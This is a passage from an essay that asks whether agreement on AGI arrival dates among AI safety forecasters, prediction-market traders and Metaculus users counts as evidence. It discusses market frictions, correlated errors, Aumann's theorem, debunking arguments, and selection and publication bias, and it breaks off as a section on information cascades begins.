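Betting markets tend to overprice unlikely events when bets lock up money for years. Suppose an exchange offered a contract on AGI by the end of 2035, nine years from now, and a trader was certain AGI would not arrive by then. A "No" share would pay this trader $1 in nine years, which at 4% interest is worth about 70 cents today (1/1.04⁹ ≈ 0.70). "Yes" and "No" together cost about $1, so even this trader would have no reason to bet against "Yes" at 30 cents. A milder skeptic, who gives AGI a 20% chance, would stay out until "Yes" passed 44 cents. Both could sell before the deadline, but at a profit only if other people had come round to their view. People who bet on "Yes" may wait less, because they collect as soon as the event happens.

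Interest on open positions reduces the problem. Kalshi has paid it since 2024, and Polymarket has paid a similar reward on selected long-dated contracts. The AGI contracts are also shorter than the example. Kalshi's furthest deadline is the end of 2029, and at a 4% annual interest rate, a dollar paid then is worth about 89 cents now.

Thin trading is probably the bigger obstacle for the existing contracts. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged $78,000 on Polymarket's 2026 contract, with an average trade of about $23, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. The same page lists a market on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of the month, with a volume of $3.15 million. Bets on a single OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million in late 2025, according to The Information. A trader who was sure that OpenAI would make no announcement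 in 2026 could have bought "No" at 88 cents in June. Investing $5,000 would have earned them about $680, too little to get many people to research AGI, and even that assumes their purchase didn't move the price, which is optimistic in a market with about $9,100 of liquidity. Fees were a much smaller obstacle, totaling $71 on the $78,000 traded.

Traders must also consider who will decide the outcome. Polymarket's rules rely on official information from OpenAI and a consensus of credible reporting, but ClearMarket points out that the rules don't specify which prevails if the two conflict. Disputes go to UMA, where holders of a crypto token vote. If an OpenAI executive said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, the vote could go against a trader who was right about the technology.

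The last problem is specific to bets on events that could change everything. Winnings are of no use to someone who expects AGI to kill everyone, and of little use to someone who expects it to make everyone rich. The people with the most dramatic expectations therefore have the weakest reason to buy "Yes," which lowers prices, whereas locked-up money tends to raise the price of an unlikely event. Bond and share markets, which hold far more money, have a version of this problem. So does Metaculus, where 168 forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%. Many people in AI safety would give a much higher figure, but nobody could collect points for correctly predicting extinction, so the 1% is weak evidence that Metaculus users disagree with them.

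### Who is behind the numbers

Most forecasters and traders appear under usernames, so nobody can count how many of them work on AI safety. The number of people who had answered Metaculus's question on weakly general AI grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 by early 2023 and about 1,800 by 2026. Some participants are AI agents. In a comment on Manifold, three agents running on Anthropic's Claude introduced themselves as traders.

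Links to the safety community are easier to see among the people who wrote the questions than among the forecasters who answered them. "Anthony" is Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known organizations that campaign on AI risk. Barnett went on to work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and then co-founded a company that aims to automate work. He has argued about timelines on the safety community's forums for years, though he doesn't speak for that community.

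Forecasters also read the community's work. In November 2026 the key factors on the general-AI question included a new post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. According to its title, the "intelligence explosion," a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, now looks likely in 2027 after all. As the "after all" suggests, the group had moved to later dates and then back, much as the Metaculus median did. The group and Metaculus users may have reacted to the same events, or some users may have followed the group.

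Forecasters also borrow from other platforms. The creator of *AGI When* pointed traders to Metaculus for possible test criteria and quoted a Metaculus median in the description. A trader later remarked that the gap between the two sites had closed and both forecasts were 2030, though the definitions differed. Someone who cites Metaculus and Manifold as two sources for an early date may be counting much of the same opinion twice.

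Metaculus is therefore closer to another poll of the community and its readers than to an outside check on them, although its open membership probably lets in more dissent than an invitation-only summit. Traders on the real-money exchanges are more likely to be outsiders, and some of their prices can already be compared with outcomes. In early 2025 they gave OpenAI a 24% to 27% chance of announcing AGI that year. As the deadline passed, "No" was trading at 99.9 cents, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, and late that year the price for a 2026 announcement was only 11% to 15%. But none of these real-money contracts runs past 2029 or depends on whether AGI actually exists, so traders who agree with the safety leaders about 2033 can't bet directly against traders who agree with LEAP's panel about 2050.

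## When agreement among forecasters counts as evidence

The safety community's polls and the Metaculus forecast all put AGI between 2030 and 2035. To someone with no time to study AI, that looks like a good reason to believe the date. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many informed people expect AGI by about 2035.
2. They reached that view largely independently of one another.
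3. They are better than chance at questions of this kind.
4. So AGI will probably arrive by about 2035.

*Consensus Gentium* (Kelly 2011) examines the old argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists, and gives two reasons why other people's beliefs can be evidence. First, they may have evidence that we lack, so their belief can stand in for it. Second, their beliefs can help us catch errors in our reasoning. If several colleagues repeat a long calculation and all get a different answer from ours, we should suspect a mistake, even if they used the same figures. An economist who has read everything the safety community has read could therefore still learn something from the fact that its members agree.

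Kelly also describes a case in which agreement provides no evidence. A man frames his butler so skillfully that everyone reasonably concludes the butler is guilty. Their agreement gives the man no reason to think so too, because he knows his frame-up produced it.

Many informed people expect AGI by 2035, but many others don't, including most of LEAP's panel. An outsider who counts only the safety community as informed needs a reason independent of that community's forecasts. Otherwise the choice of group guarantees the agreement. Some people with short timelines acknowledge this disagreement. A contributor to *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years, but grants that there is no consensus. The contributor also says that deferring to other experts would not lengthen this forecast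 by much.

### Shared errors

Suppose 59 people set their watches by the same church clock. Averaging the times on their watches corrects for the ones that run fast or slow, but not for an error in the clock itself.

Forecasts work the same way. Part of each forecaster's error is private and part is common to the group. If all the forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, then *r* is the common part's share of the variance. The average of *n* such forecasts has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, where σ² is the variance for one forecaster. The average of *m* independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of opinions:

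effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derive this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and remark that the upper bounds on precision tend to be remarkably low. The effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/r, however large the group.

| Correlation between errors | 59 forecasters are worth | 1,900 forecasters are worth |
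|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between forecasters is 0.5, the forecasts of the 59 safety leaders provide about as much information as two independent forecasts. The same would be true of the forecasts of all 1,900 people on the Metaculus question.

Experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite an average correlation of 0.60 among staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. These are correlations between judgments, and good forecasters agree partly because they all track the truth. The formula uses the correlation between their errors instead. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with the true values in 40 panels of at least ten experts each.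 The mean correlation between experts, measured by where the truth fell in each one's probability distribution, was 0.39. At that level, 59 forecasters count as about two and a half independent ones.

Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives, but the safety leaders' answers give a rough idea of it. Half of their medians fell within a five-year span, which suggests a standard deviation of just under four years. If their errors were independent, the average of all 59 would typically miss by about six months, and hardly anyone believes AGI can be dated that precisely. If a typical leader's error is more like ten years, most of it must be common to the group. The correlation would then be about 0.86, and the 59 forecasts together would carry little more information than one.

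Some of that common error would remain even if every forecaster reasoned perfectly. For example, a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could make all their forecasts too early. Forecasters can also agree without influencing each other, because the things they watch move together. Broomell and Budescu model a judgment as a weighted sum of cues plus noise, and find that the correlation between the cues is central to how closely judgments agree. Suppose one forecaster watches only benchmark scores and another watches only AI companies' revenue. If scores and revenue have a correlation of 0.8, the two forecasts will too, apart from noise.

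A high correlation therefore doesn't prove copying or a shared prior, though copying would raise it. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a post written for the community, suggests that members may treat each other's views as independent when all their knowledge about timelines comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people." If that is right, thousands of people could repeat the date without adding to what those ten know.

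The formula also implies that, at a correlation of 0.5, one newcomer who is as accurate as the leaders but whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add half as much information as all 59 leaders provide together. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier work by Robin Hogarth, which similarly concluded that choosing experts who lower a group's average correlation can be better than choosing the most accurate individuals.

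### Whether agreement is a sign of skill

The argument also depends on the forecasters being good at this kind of question, which their agreement doesn't establish. In Cooke's panels, agreement did not predict performance. When more of a panel's best guesses fell on the same side of the truth, its percentage errors tended to be smaller but its probability ranges less reliable, though neither relationship was strong.

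Cooke found a sharper pattern when he checked whether experts' 90% ranges contained the true value. In panels that were accurate overall, the experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the most accurate, while in inaccurate panels the dissenters did better. Cooke admits that this is hardly surprising, but it means that an outsider has to know whether a group is reliable before its agreement is much use. His experts were also estimating quantities in their own fields, whereas no one has a record of forecasting the arrival of AGI.

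### Whether the group would have agreed anyway

Even skilled forecasters' agreement on a date is not evidence for it if they would have given that date whether or not it was correct, because the likelihood ratio of their agreement is then 1. Meierding applied Bayes' rule to the argument from religious belief and concluded that it is a valid inductive argument whose strength depends on who believes what.

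Let S be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by 2035, and let A be the observation that the community agrees on a date around then. Learning A multiplies the odds on S by P(A | S) / P(A | not S).

Consider an outsider who starts with a 20% probability of S and imagines two different communities.

| | Would agree if S is true | Would agree if S is false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
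| Community that nearly always agrees | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Community that seldom agrees on a mistake | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 64% |

Forecasters in the first community would almost certainly agree whether or not short timelines were right, so their agreement barely changes the outsider's view. Those in the second would agree 70% of the time if short timelines were right but seldom if they were wrong, so their agreement is much stronger evidence.

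The debate should therefore be about how likely the community would have been to agree on a short timeline if AGI were decades away. Such agreement would be likely if people who expect late dates rarely join, or if members mostly repeat one another. It would be less likely if members' dates depend on what AI can do. In early 2022, Metaculus' median was 2057, so its forecasters, at least, have not always given an early date. They reacted to the progress that followed, though they may have overreacted.

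Correlated errors affect the likelihood ratio too. Suppose one forecaster's date would be weak evidence for S, with a ratio of 1.5. If 59 people gave the same date and their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the power of 59, which would take the outsider from 20% to odds of about six billion to one. If the errors were correlated and normally distributed, the exponent would instead be the effective number of opinions. The outsider would then end up at about 90% with a correlation of 0.1, and at about 36% with a correlation of 0.5. Two people who disagreed only about the correlation, and agreed even on how skilled each forecaster is, could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same poll.

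### Aumann's theorem and lasting disagreement

Safety leaders and LEAP's panelists could also learn from each other, and a well-known theorem suggests that they should then agree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

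The proof is short. Let *p* be the prior that Ann and Ben share, and let *P* be the smallest event containing the true state of the world that is common knowledge between them. Ann's information divides *P* into several possible situations. In each one she gives event *A* the probability q₁, since her probability is common knowledge. Her average across *P* must also be q₁, so p(A | P) = q₁. The same reasoning about Ben gives p(A | P) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

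Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The exchange is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because three heads and a tail would also have led Ann to say 2/3. The theorem implies that they will still reach the same probability if they keep revising and comparing their estimates. Similarly, an AGI forecaster who says "2033" may have had one conversation about AI or spent a year building a model, and the date alone doesn't show which.

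In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), Cowen and Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows." Yet both groups' forecasts are public and their medians are still 17 years apart, so at least one condition of Aumann's theorem must fail. Few forecasters can have compared dates in the way the theorem requires, and Aumann notes that knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough. Some may think the other group reasons badly. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Aumann's proof also relies on unstated assumptions, including that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates on it correctly.

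The priors may also differ. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, and that this might count against the common-prior assumption. He didn't think this was conclusive, since people may suspect one another of systematic biases. The gap between safety leaders and LEAP could therefore come from different priors, but it doesn't prove that their priors differ.

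Even with different priors, the two groups could learn from each other by asking how far the evidence had moved each person. Someone who went from 5% to 50% on S has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, while someone who went from 40% to 50% has found evidence with a ratio of only 1.5. An outsider at 20% who had seen none of this evidence but trusted their reading of it should move to 83% after hearing from the first person alone, but only to 27% after hearing from the second alone. Surveys that report only current dates don't show how far the evidence moved each forecaster.

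### Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Skeptics often say that members of the community expect AGI soon only because of the people they spend time with. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one that attacks a belief by explaining how someone came to hold it. They disagree about whether such arguments work.

A standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups had heard the same arguments, so he worried that he held his view because he had gone to Oxford.

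Ronald Dworkin thought that a person in this position could keep the belief and consider the upbringing that led to it good luck. A belief's history doesn't weaken good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues instead that any force in Cohen's worry comes from the fact that other intelligent people disagree, or would disagree, so the belief's origin adds nothing further.

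Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies to both. She imagines an experiment in which researchers show participants data about pet therapy after using subliminal images to make half of them misread it. A participant who finds the data compelling and then learns about the images can't reasonably assume they were in the other half, since there is a 50% chance they were not. This gives them a reason for doubt even if nobody disagrees with them. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it.

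Her principle gives a test for AGI forecasts. Suppose a student who joined an AI safety group, but could as easily have joined an economics department, now expects AGI by 2033. The student should ask whether anything besides the arguments about dates suggests that safety groups are better places to learn about the future of AI. If the two seem equally good, and people leave them with dates decades apart, the student should be less confident. If safety researchers have made better predictions about AI in the past, the student has an independent reason to trust the group. A social explanation for the belief doesn't by itself show whether it is true, because people also learn true things from their friends.

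Even a successful debunking argument has a limited effect. Suppose the community's agreement has moved an outsider from 20% to 64%, and the outsider then learns that members would have agreed whether or not AGI was near. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, so the outsider should return to 20%, but not go lower, because the discovery doesn't show that AGI is far off. It also doesn't weaken the community's arguments. If the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing exponentially, that is true regardless of why people first paid attention to it.

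Refuting those arguments is a separate task. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attempts it by arguing that many statements of short timelines rest on narratives, ad hoc models and mistaken reasoning. The post uses "evidence" as in evidence-based policy, which is a stricter standard than Bayes' rule because an observation can have a likelihood ratio above 1 and still be too weak to justify a policy.

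### The same tests for long timelines

People who expect AGI after 2050 may share their own assumption that the future will continue much like the past. This assumption has a good deal of support, since most predictions of sudden transformation have failed. But someone who relied on it entirely would predict a late date whether AGI was 5 years away or 50.

Suppose outsiders would give late dates with probability 0.9 if AGI is not coming by 2035 and 0.8 if it is. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20% should then lower it only to about 18% after hearing those dates. The outsiders' agreement would be as uninformative as that of the community that nearly always agrees.

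Outsiders' errors can be correlated too. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the task and occupation forecasts were 69 years apart, so at least one wording pushed thousands of answers in the same direction. Surveying more people would not have corrected this. LEAP's panelists come from several professions, which may make their errors less alike, but they all answer identically worded questions.

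Both sides are likely to find debunking arguments more convincing when the target is someone else. One experiment in *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* found that people were more skeptical of explanations tracing a belief to abnormal mental functioning when the belief was their own, and less skeptical when it was an opposing one. A safety researcher may readily accept that economists are in denial, and an economist may readily accept that safety researchers belong to something like a cult. Either explanation gives a reason to doubt the other side's date only if it passes Vavova's test without assuming that the date is wrong.

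### Observations that would separate evidence from a prior

If AGI arrived in 2033, the community's date would be right, but that wouldn't show whether its members had read the evidence well or started from a lucky assumption. A useful test needs an outcome that is more likely under one explanation than the other, and several such tests are possible before AGI arrives.

| Test | If evidence explains the short timelines | If a shared prior explains them |
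|---|---|---|
| Well-informed outsiders spend weeks studying the community's evidence | Most move toward its dates | Most accept the data but keep their own dates |
| Researchers record newcomers' dates before and after they study the evidence | Dates become earlier with study | Dates are early from the start |
| AI progresses more slowly than members expected | Their dates move later, by about as much as equally surprising progress moves them earlier | Their dates hardly move |
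| Both groups forecast measurable AI results a year ahead | The community is more accurate | The community is no more accurate, or expects results too soon |
| Analysts put outsiders' assumptions into the community's forecasting models | The date moves by a few years | The date moves by decades |
| Surveys ask about specific abilities without mentioning AGI | The answers fit members' AGI dates | The answers imply later dates |

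Each test also applies to people with long timelines, for instance by checking whether they move their dates earlier when AI beats their expectations.

The year-ahead forecasts are the easiest to score, but the scores might not reveal disagreement over how to infer from benchmark results when AI could do whole jobs. A prior about that inference would be easier to detect if outsiders studied the same evidence, or if analysts changed the assumption in a model and measured how far the forecast date moved.

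## Who joins the community, who stays and who speaks

A group can agree on early dates, whatever the evidence, if people who expect late dates never join. Someone who thinks AGI is 80 years away has little reason to spend a career making it safe. The people working on AI safety would then expect AGI soon, even if none of them had reasoned badly or copied anyone.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about AI researchers:

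1. People's timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and their understanding of technological history.
2. People who are optimistic about AI for those other reasons are more likely to enter the field.
3. Experts' dates rest largely on personal judgment, not on a procedure that others could check.
4. So experts' dates are earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had become equally well informed.

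The argument also applies to AI safety if the second step is changed. People join the safety community more out of worry than optimism, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to worry. The third step matters because a fixed formula would give the same date no matter who used it.

### An example in which everyone has the same evidence

Suppose 1,000 people have read the same papers, and each estimates how many years remain until AGI. The estimates follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 0.7, so about two-thirds of them fall between 12 and 50 years. The 200 people with the shortest estimates form a community.

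Everyone in it expects AGI within 13.9 years. On the logarithmic scale, the average member is 1.4 standard deviations below the center, so the typical member's estimate (the geometric mean) is:

25 × e^(−1.4 × 0.7) ≈ 9.4 years

The median member says 10 years and the median outsider says 30. If the evidence supports 25 years, the median member is 15 years too early and the median outsider is 5 years too late.

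In reality, a person's timeline is only one influence on whether they join. The next table shows the typical member's estimate when timelines have less influence on who joins and when fewer people join.

| Correlation between a short estimate and interest in joining | 1 in 5 join | 1 in 20 join | 1 in 1,000 join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 years | 5.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 15.3 years | 12.1 years | 7.7 years |
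| 0.25 | 19.6 years | 17.4 years | 13.9 years |

In a very small community, even a weak link has a large effect. But all of these inputs are invented, so the example illustrates a mechanism and doesn't provide estimates for the real community.

It also shows that members' dates can still carry information. If the fifth of people with the shortest timelines always join, and new evidence doubles everyone's estimate, the members' median moves from 10 years to 20. An outsider who knew the rule could correct for the selection. If people instead join whenever they expect AGI within 15 years, 23% join at first, and their median is about 11 years. After everyone's estimate doubles, the median is still only about 12 years, and the evidence shows up mainly in the community's size, which falls to 4% of people.

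### What the groups predicted

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares predictions from public statements collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization. It gives the median predicted date for human-level AI in statements made since 2000.

| Group | Number of statements | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
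| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers were people trying to build human-level AI or working directly on the problem, so they are only a rough stand-in for today's safety community. About 85% of them gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher, according to Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*

The samples are tiny, and the categories are rough. A colleague of Grace's sorted people into groups, mostly from what he knew of them. He didn't think he had looked at their predicted dates first, but he probably already knew some of those dates. Grace warns against reading much into the 70-year gap between futurists and others, because the two groups total 12 people and the line between them is blurry. The statements were also made over at least 12 years, so the same predicted date could mean quite different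 waits. A separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

Even if the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is real, selection is only one possible cause. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), or they may be close enough to the work to see something that others will learn later. Grace considered whether the shape of the predictions could distinguish these explanations. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, selection might reproduce the early part of the other researchers' curve, and expertise might produce a narrower band of dates. All three fit the data roughly equally well, though she found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap.

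AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' forecasts as an upper limit on selection bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. Wishful thinking and overconfidence would also produce early dates, so selection would explain less of the gap. The limit isn't firm, though, because expertise could make forecasts either earlier or later. If knowing more about AI makes people expect it later, that effect could offset part of the selection bias, and the bias could be larger than the gap.

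By the same reasoning, selection could explain anything from none to nearly all of the roughly two-decade gap between the safety leaders and LEAP's panel. A selection effect is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it is.

### Joining because the evidence was persuasive

Members can reply that the evidence led them to expect AGI soon, and that they joined because of that expectation. If so, the community would still consist of people with early dates, but those dates would reflect evidence that outsiders had missed. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one former skeptic says they once thought that AI was "a nothingburger" and that a forecast of AGI by 2047 was ludicrously optimistic, but changed their mind after watching AI progress.

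Surveys can't easily separate persuasion from selection. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, those least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Learning about those ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

Following the same people over time is more informative. *Analyze transcripts*, a write-up of interviews with AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, reports that 51% of those contacted five or six months later said the interview had a lasting effect. So people can change their minds, or at least say they have, after a single conversation, but this result doesn't show how far any of them moved their timelines.

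Figures from a 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, suggest that selection into the field begins before people take such courses. When the course began, 18 participants were working on AI safety. By 2024, 123 participants, or 37% of the cohort, were doing so roughly full-time. The organizers estimated that only 20 of the 105 additional people would not have been in the field without the course, so most of the others were apparently already on their way into it.

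A community can also be heavily selected even if its members' stories of conversion are sincere. Imagine 100 people who all expect AGI in 2050 and then study the same arguments. Half are impressed, move their forecasts to 2035 and join the community. The other half find the arguments weaker than they had expected, move to 2065 and go back to their old jobs. The average forecast is still 2050, but every member can truthfully say that the evidence persuaded them. To learn that the average hadn't changed, outsiders would also need to hear from the 50 who left.

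### Which arguments get developed

When people leave the community, it loses their objections. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere argues that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments about AGI, while no comparable community has put the same effort into looking for arguments against. Sempere is close to the community he criticizes, since he belongs to Samotsvety, Eli Lifland's forecasting team.

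One of Sempere's teammates compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so a fair-minded newcomer who reads the literature will find an answer to nearly every objection. Likewise, a neuroscientist who thinks it's absurd to expect AGI soon probably won't spend five years explaining why. If asked on the spot, they might give a poor argument that an AI safety researcher could easily rebut, though they might have a much better one after years of work.

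Sempere adds that newcomers often have different reasons for doubt, so a well-prepared member can deal with each objection separately. Nobody weighs all the objections together. This kind of selection affects even a reader who joined with no view about dates, because the arguments available to read already favor one side.

The essay is mainly about extinction risk, but Sempere also concludes that AGI soon is less certain than the community makes it seem. Forecasting models show a similar imbalance. Sarma and colleagues find few independent modelers of AGI timelines, and no systematic effort by outsiders to reproduce the influential models or test them under other assumptions. People who think the exercise is misguided are unlikely to build rival models.

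Commenters on Sempere's essay replied that academics win praise for showing what current AI can't do, so plenty of people have worked on the skeptical side without forming a community. Many people have indeed studied the limits of particular systems, but far fewer have used those limits to build a detailed forecast of a late date that readers could compare with the community's forecasts. The teammate also concedes that a view isn't false just because more effort has gone into arguing for it than against it. Biologists, for example, have written far more careful arguments for evolution than creationists have written against it.

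Selection can continue after people join. In one member's account of AI safety within effective altruism, the people who feel the most urgency are the most motivated to contribute, so they become senior, choose the research agenda and fund projects that fit their views of AI. Newcomers then absorb those views. Sempere also finds it suspicious that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks local leaders treat short timelines as the rational view, which gives newcomers a social reason to find arguments for them. But several leading AI companies are in the Bay Area, so people who move there may learn more about AI as well as face more social pressure. Without forecast dates from people who drifted away from the community, it is hard to say how much the learning or the pressure matters.

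### Who speaks, and what they gain

Members who expect AGI soon may also be more likely to publish their forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, the phrase "homeopathy works" gets more search results than "homeopathy doesn't work," though most people probably don't believe it does. Forecasters and journalists also have more reason to publish and repeat a forecast of AGI in five years than one of AGI in the 22nd century, because the earlier date is more surprising and alarming.

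Collections of predictions can leave out some late forecasts because they don't look like forecasts. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will put it in their books, while the others may not mention AI. A reader who collects the predictions will find five dates, all before 2050. A similar problem affected MIRI's collection, which counted Ray Kurzweil's side of his Turing test bet as a prediction but left out Mitch Kapor's.

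These effects should be weaker in surveys, where people usually decide to take part before seeing the questions and can answer anonymously. When AI Impacts compared the two, surveys gave later median dates than public statements, but by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. Surveys can still lose skeptics. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which one conference speaker refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire." To check whether such refusals were skewing the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and three answered. Two of them expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third fell between the two. Their answers give no sign that skeptics had stayed away, but three people are too few to settle the matter.

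Money may also encourage early dates. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2019 that claims that AGI is near attract funding and attention, which gives organizations a reason to promote them and doubters a reason to keep quiet. Her argument is clearly plausible for a charity that works on AGI risk, since donors are more likely to give now if AGI is ten years away than if it is a hundred. One commenter objected that she had selected only the pressures toward early dates, and that nobody had shown the overall bias to be in that direction.

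Daniel Kokotajlo has made the stronger claim that the overall bias is probably toward long timelines. He accepts that selection pushes the safety community toward short ones. But he thinks people in the wider world are under more pressure to give long ones, because they don't want to seem weird and because skepticism sounds sober. He adds that many people know little about the history of technology. He is a prominent forecaster of early dates, so he has a stake in this answer, and he offers it as a suspicion, without measurements. The pressure he describes is plausible for an economist or a civil servant, who could lose standing by predicting AGI in 2030, but less so for someone whose colleagues all expect AGI by 2035.

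In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience would exist, and how they thought their peers would answer. The AI research and policy experts guessed, on average, that their group's median chance of such computers by 2040 was 32%, but it was 50%. Caviola and Saad suggest that people may feel pressure not to voice short timelines, so that such views seem rarer than they are, which would support Kokotajlo. But Caviola and Saad also suggest that the survey may have attracted people with short timelines and that participants didn't allow for this enough. The question wasn't about AGI, and the group had only 18 members.

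### The 2026 summit as a test case

The February 2026 poll that gave a median of 2033 surveyed attendees of a summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. People who expected later dates could have been less likely to be invited, to answer or to consent to publication. The organizers acknowledged that the sample probably leaned toward people who already thought AI risks deserved attention.

One critic went further, saying the organizers had invited people partly because they shared the views of a particular cluster within effective altruism, asked them to read memos by central members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. He thought the cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organizer agreed that the guest list was heavily selected, as one would expect at an event about existential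 risk. But the organizer thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied, because attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably taken the survey before reading them.

The argument over memos was mostly about which risks deserve more money, so it has little bearing on the AGI dates. The guest list matters more. Another commenter listed groups that might be missing: people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people close to Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented. Inviting more people from these groups wouldn't necessarily have made the median later, since people who want to halt AI development seldom think AGI is far away. The academics are the most likely to have made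 it later.

A broader guest list would still have left out people who never entered AI safety because they expect AGI to arrive late. One commenter noted that researchers who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

Among the poll's respondents, the correlation between AGI date and estimated existential risk was −0.25, so those who expected AGI sooner were only slightly more worried. If the correlation were equally weak among everyone who might have joined the field, a person's expected date would have had only a limited effect, through worry, on their chance of joining. But the correlation is usually weaker in a group selected this way than in the population it came from, because unworried people with late dates are missing. The correlation in the wider population was therefore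 probably stronger than −0.25.

### What records of newcomers would show

To separate selection from persuasion, researchers could ask newcomers when they expect AGI, both before they take a course or start a job in AI safety and again a year or two later, but they would have to include people who dropped out. If future members already gave much earlier dates than future dropouts in the first survey, selection would explain much of the difference. If both groups started with similar dates and even the dropouts moved earlier, persuasion would be the better explanation. Later surveys would show whether members who moved to late dates were more likely to leave.

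Researchers have followed individual forecasters outside the community in this way. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares answers from 49 AI researchers who faced the same question in 2016 and 2019. As a group, they gave later dates in 2019, though the full samples from the two surveys showed no significant change.

No similar record of people joining AI safety appears to be public. The closest is a set of surveys that asked participants in Alignment Jams, short research events for people interested in AI safety, about their attitudes before and after the event. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organizers offered to share the results privately. An attitude survey might not include AGI dates, and a short event is a poor substitute for years in the field. Course organizers could collect better data with little effort by asking one question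 about AGI on the application form and again in the follow-up survey, provided they also sent the follow-up to rejected applicants.

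## How far members rely on each other and on the same sources

Most people who want a date for AGI don't have time to work one out, but they can defer by adopting all or part of someone else's forecast. Nobody can avoid deferring altogether because, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* points out, there are too many important questions for one person to study. Copying a careful forecaster also usually works better than guessing. But the more members copy one another, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the forecast is right.

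### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can end up copying each other and ignoring what they know themselves. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review, sets out a simple version of the model.

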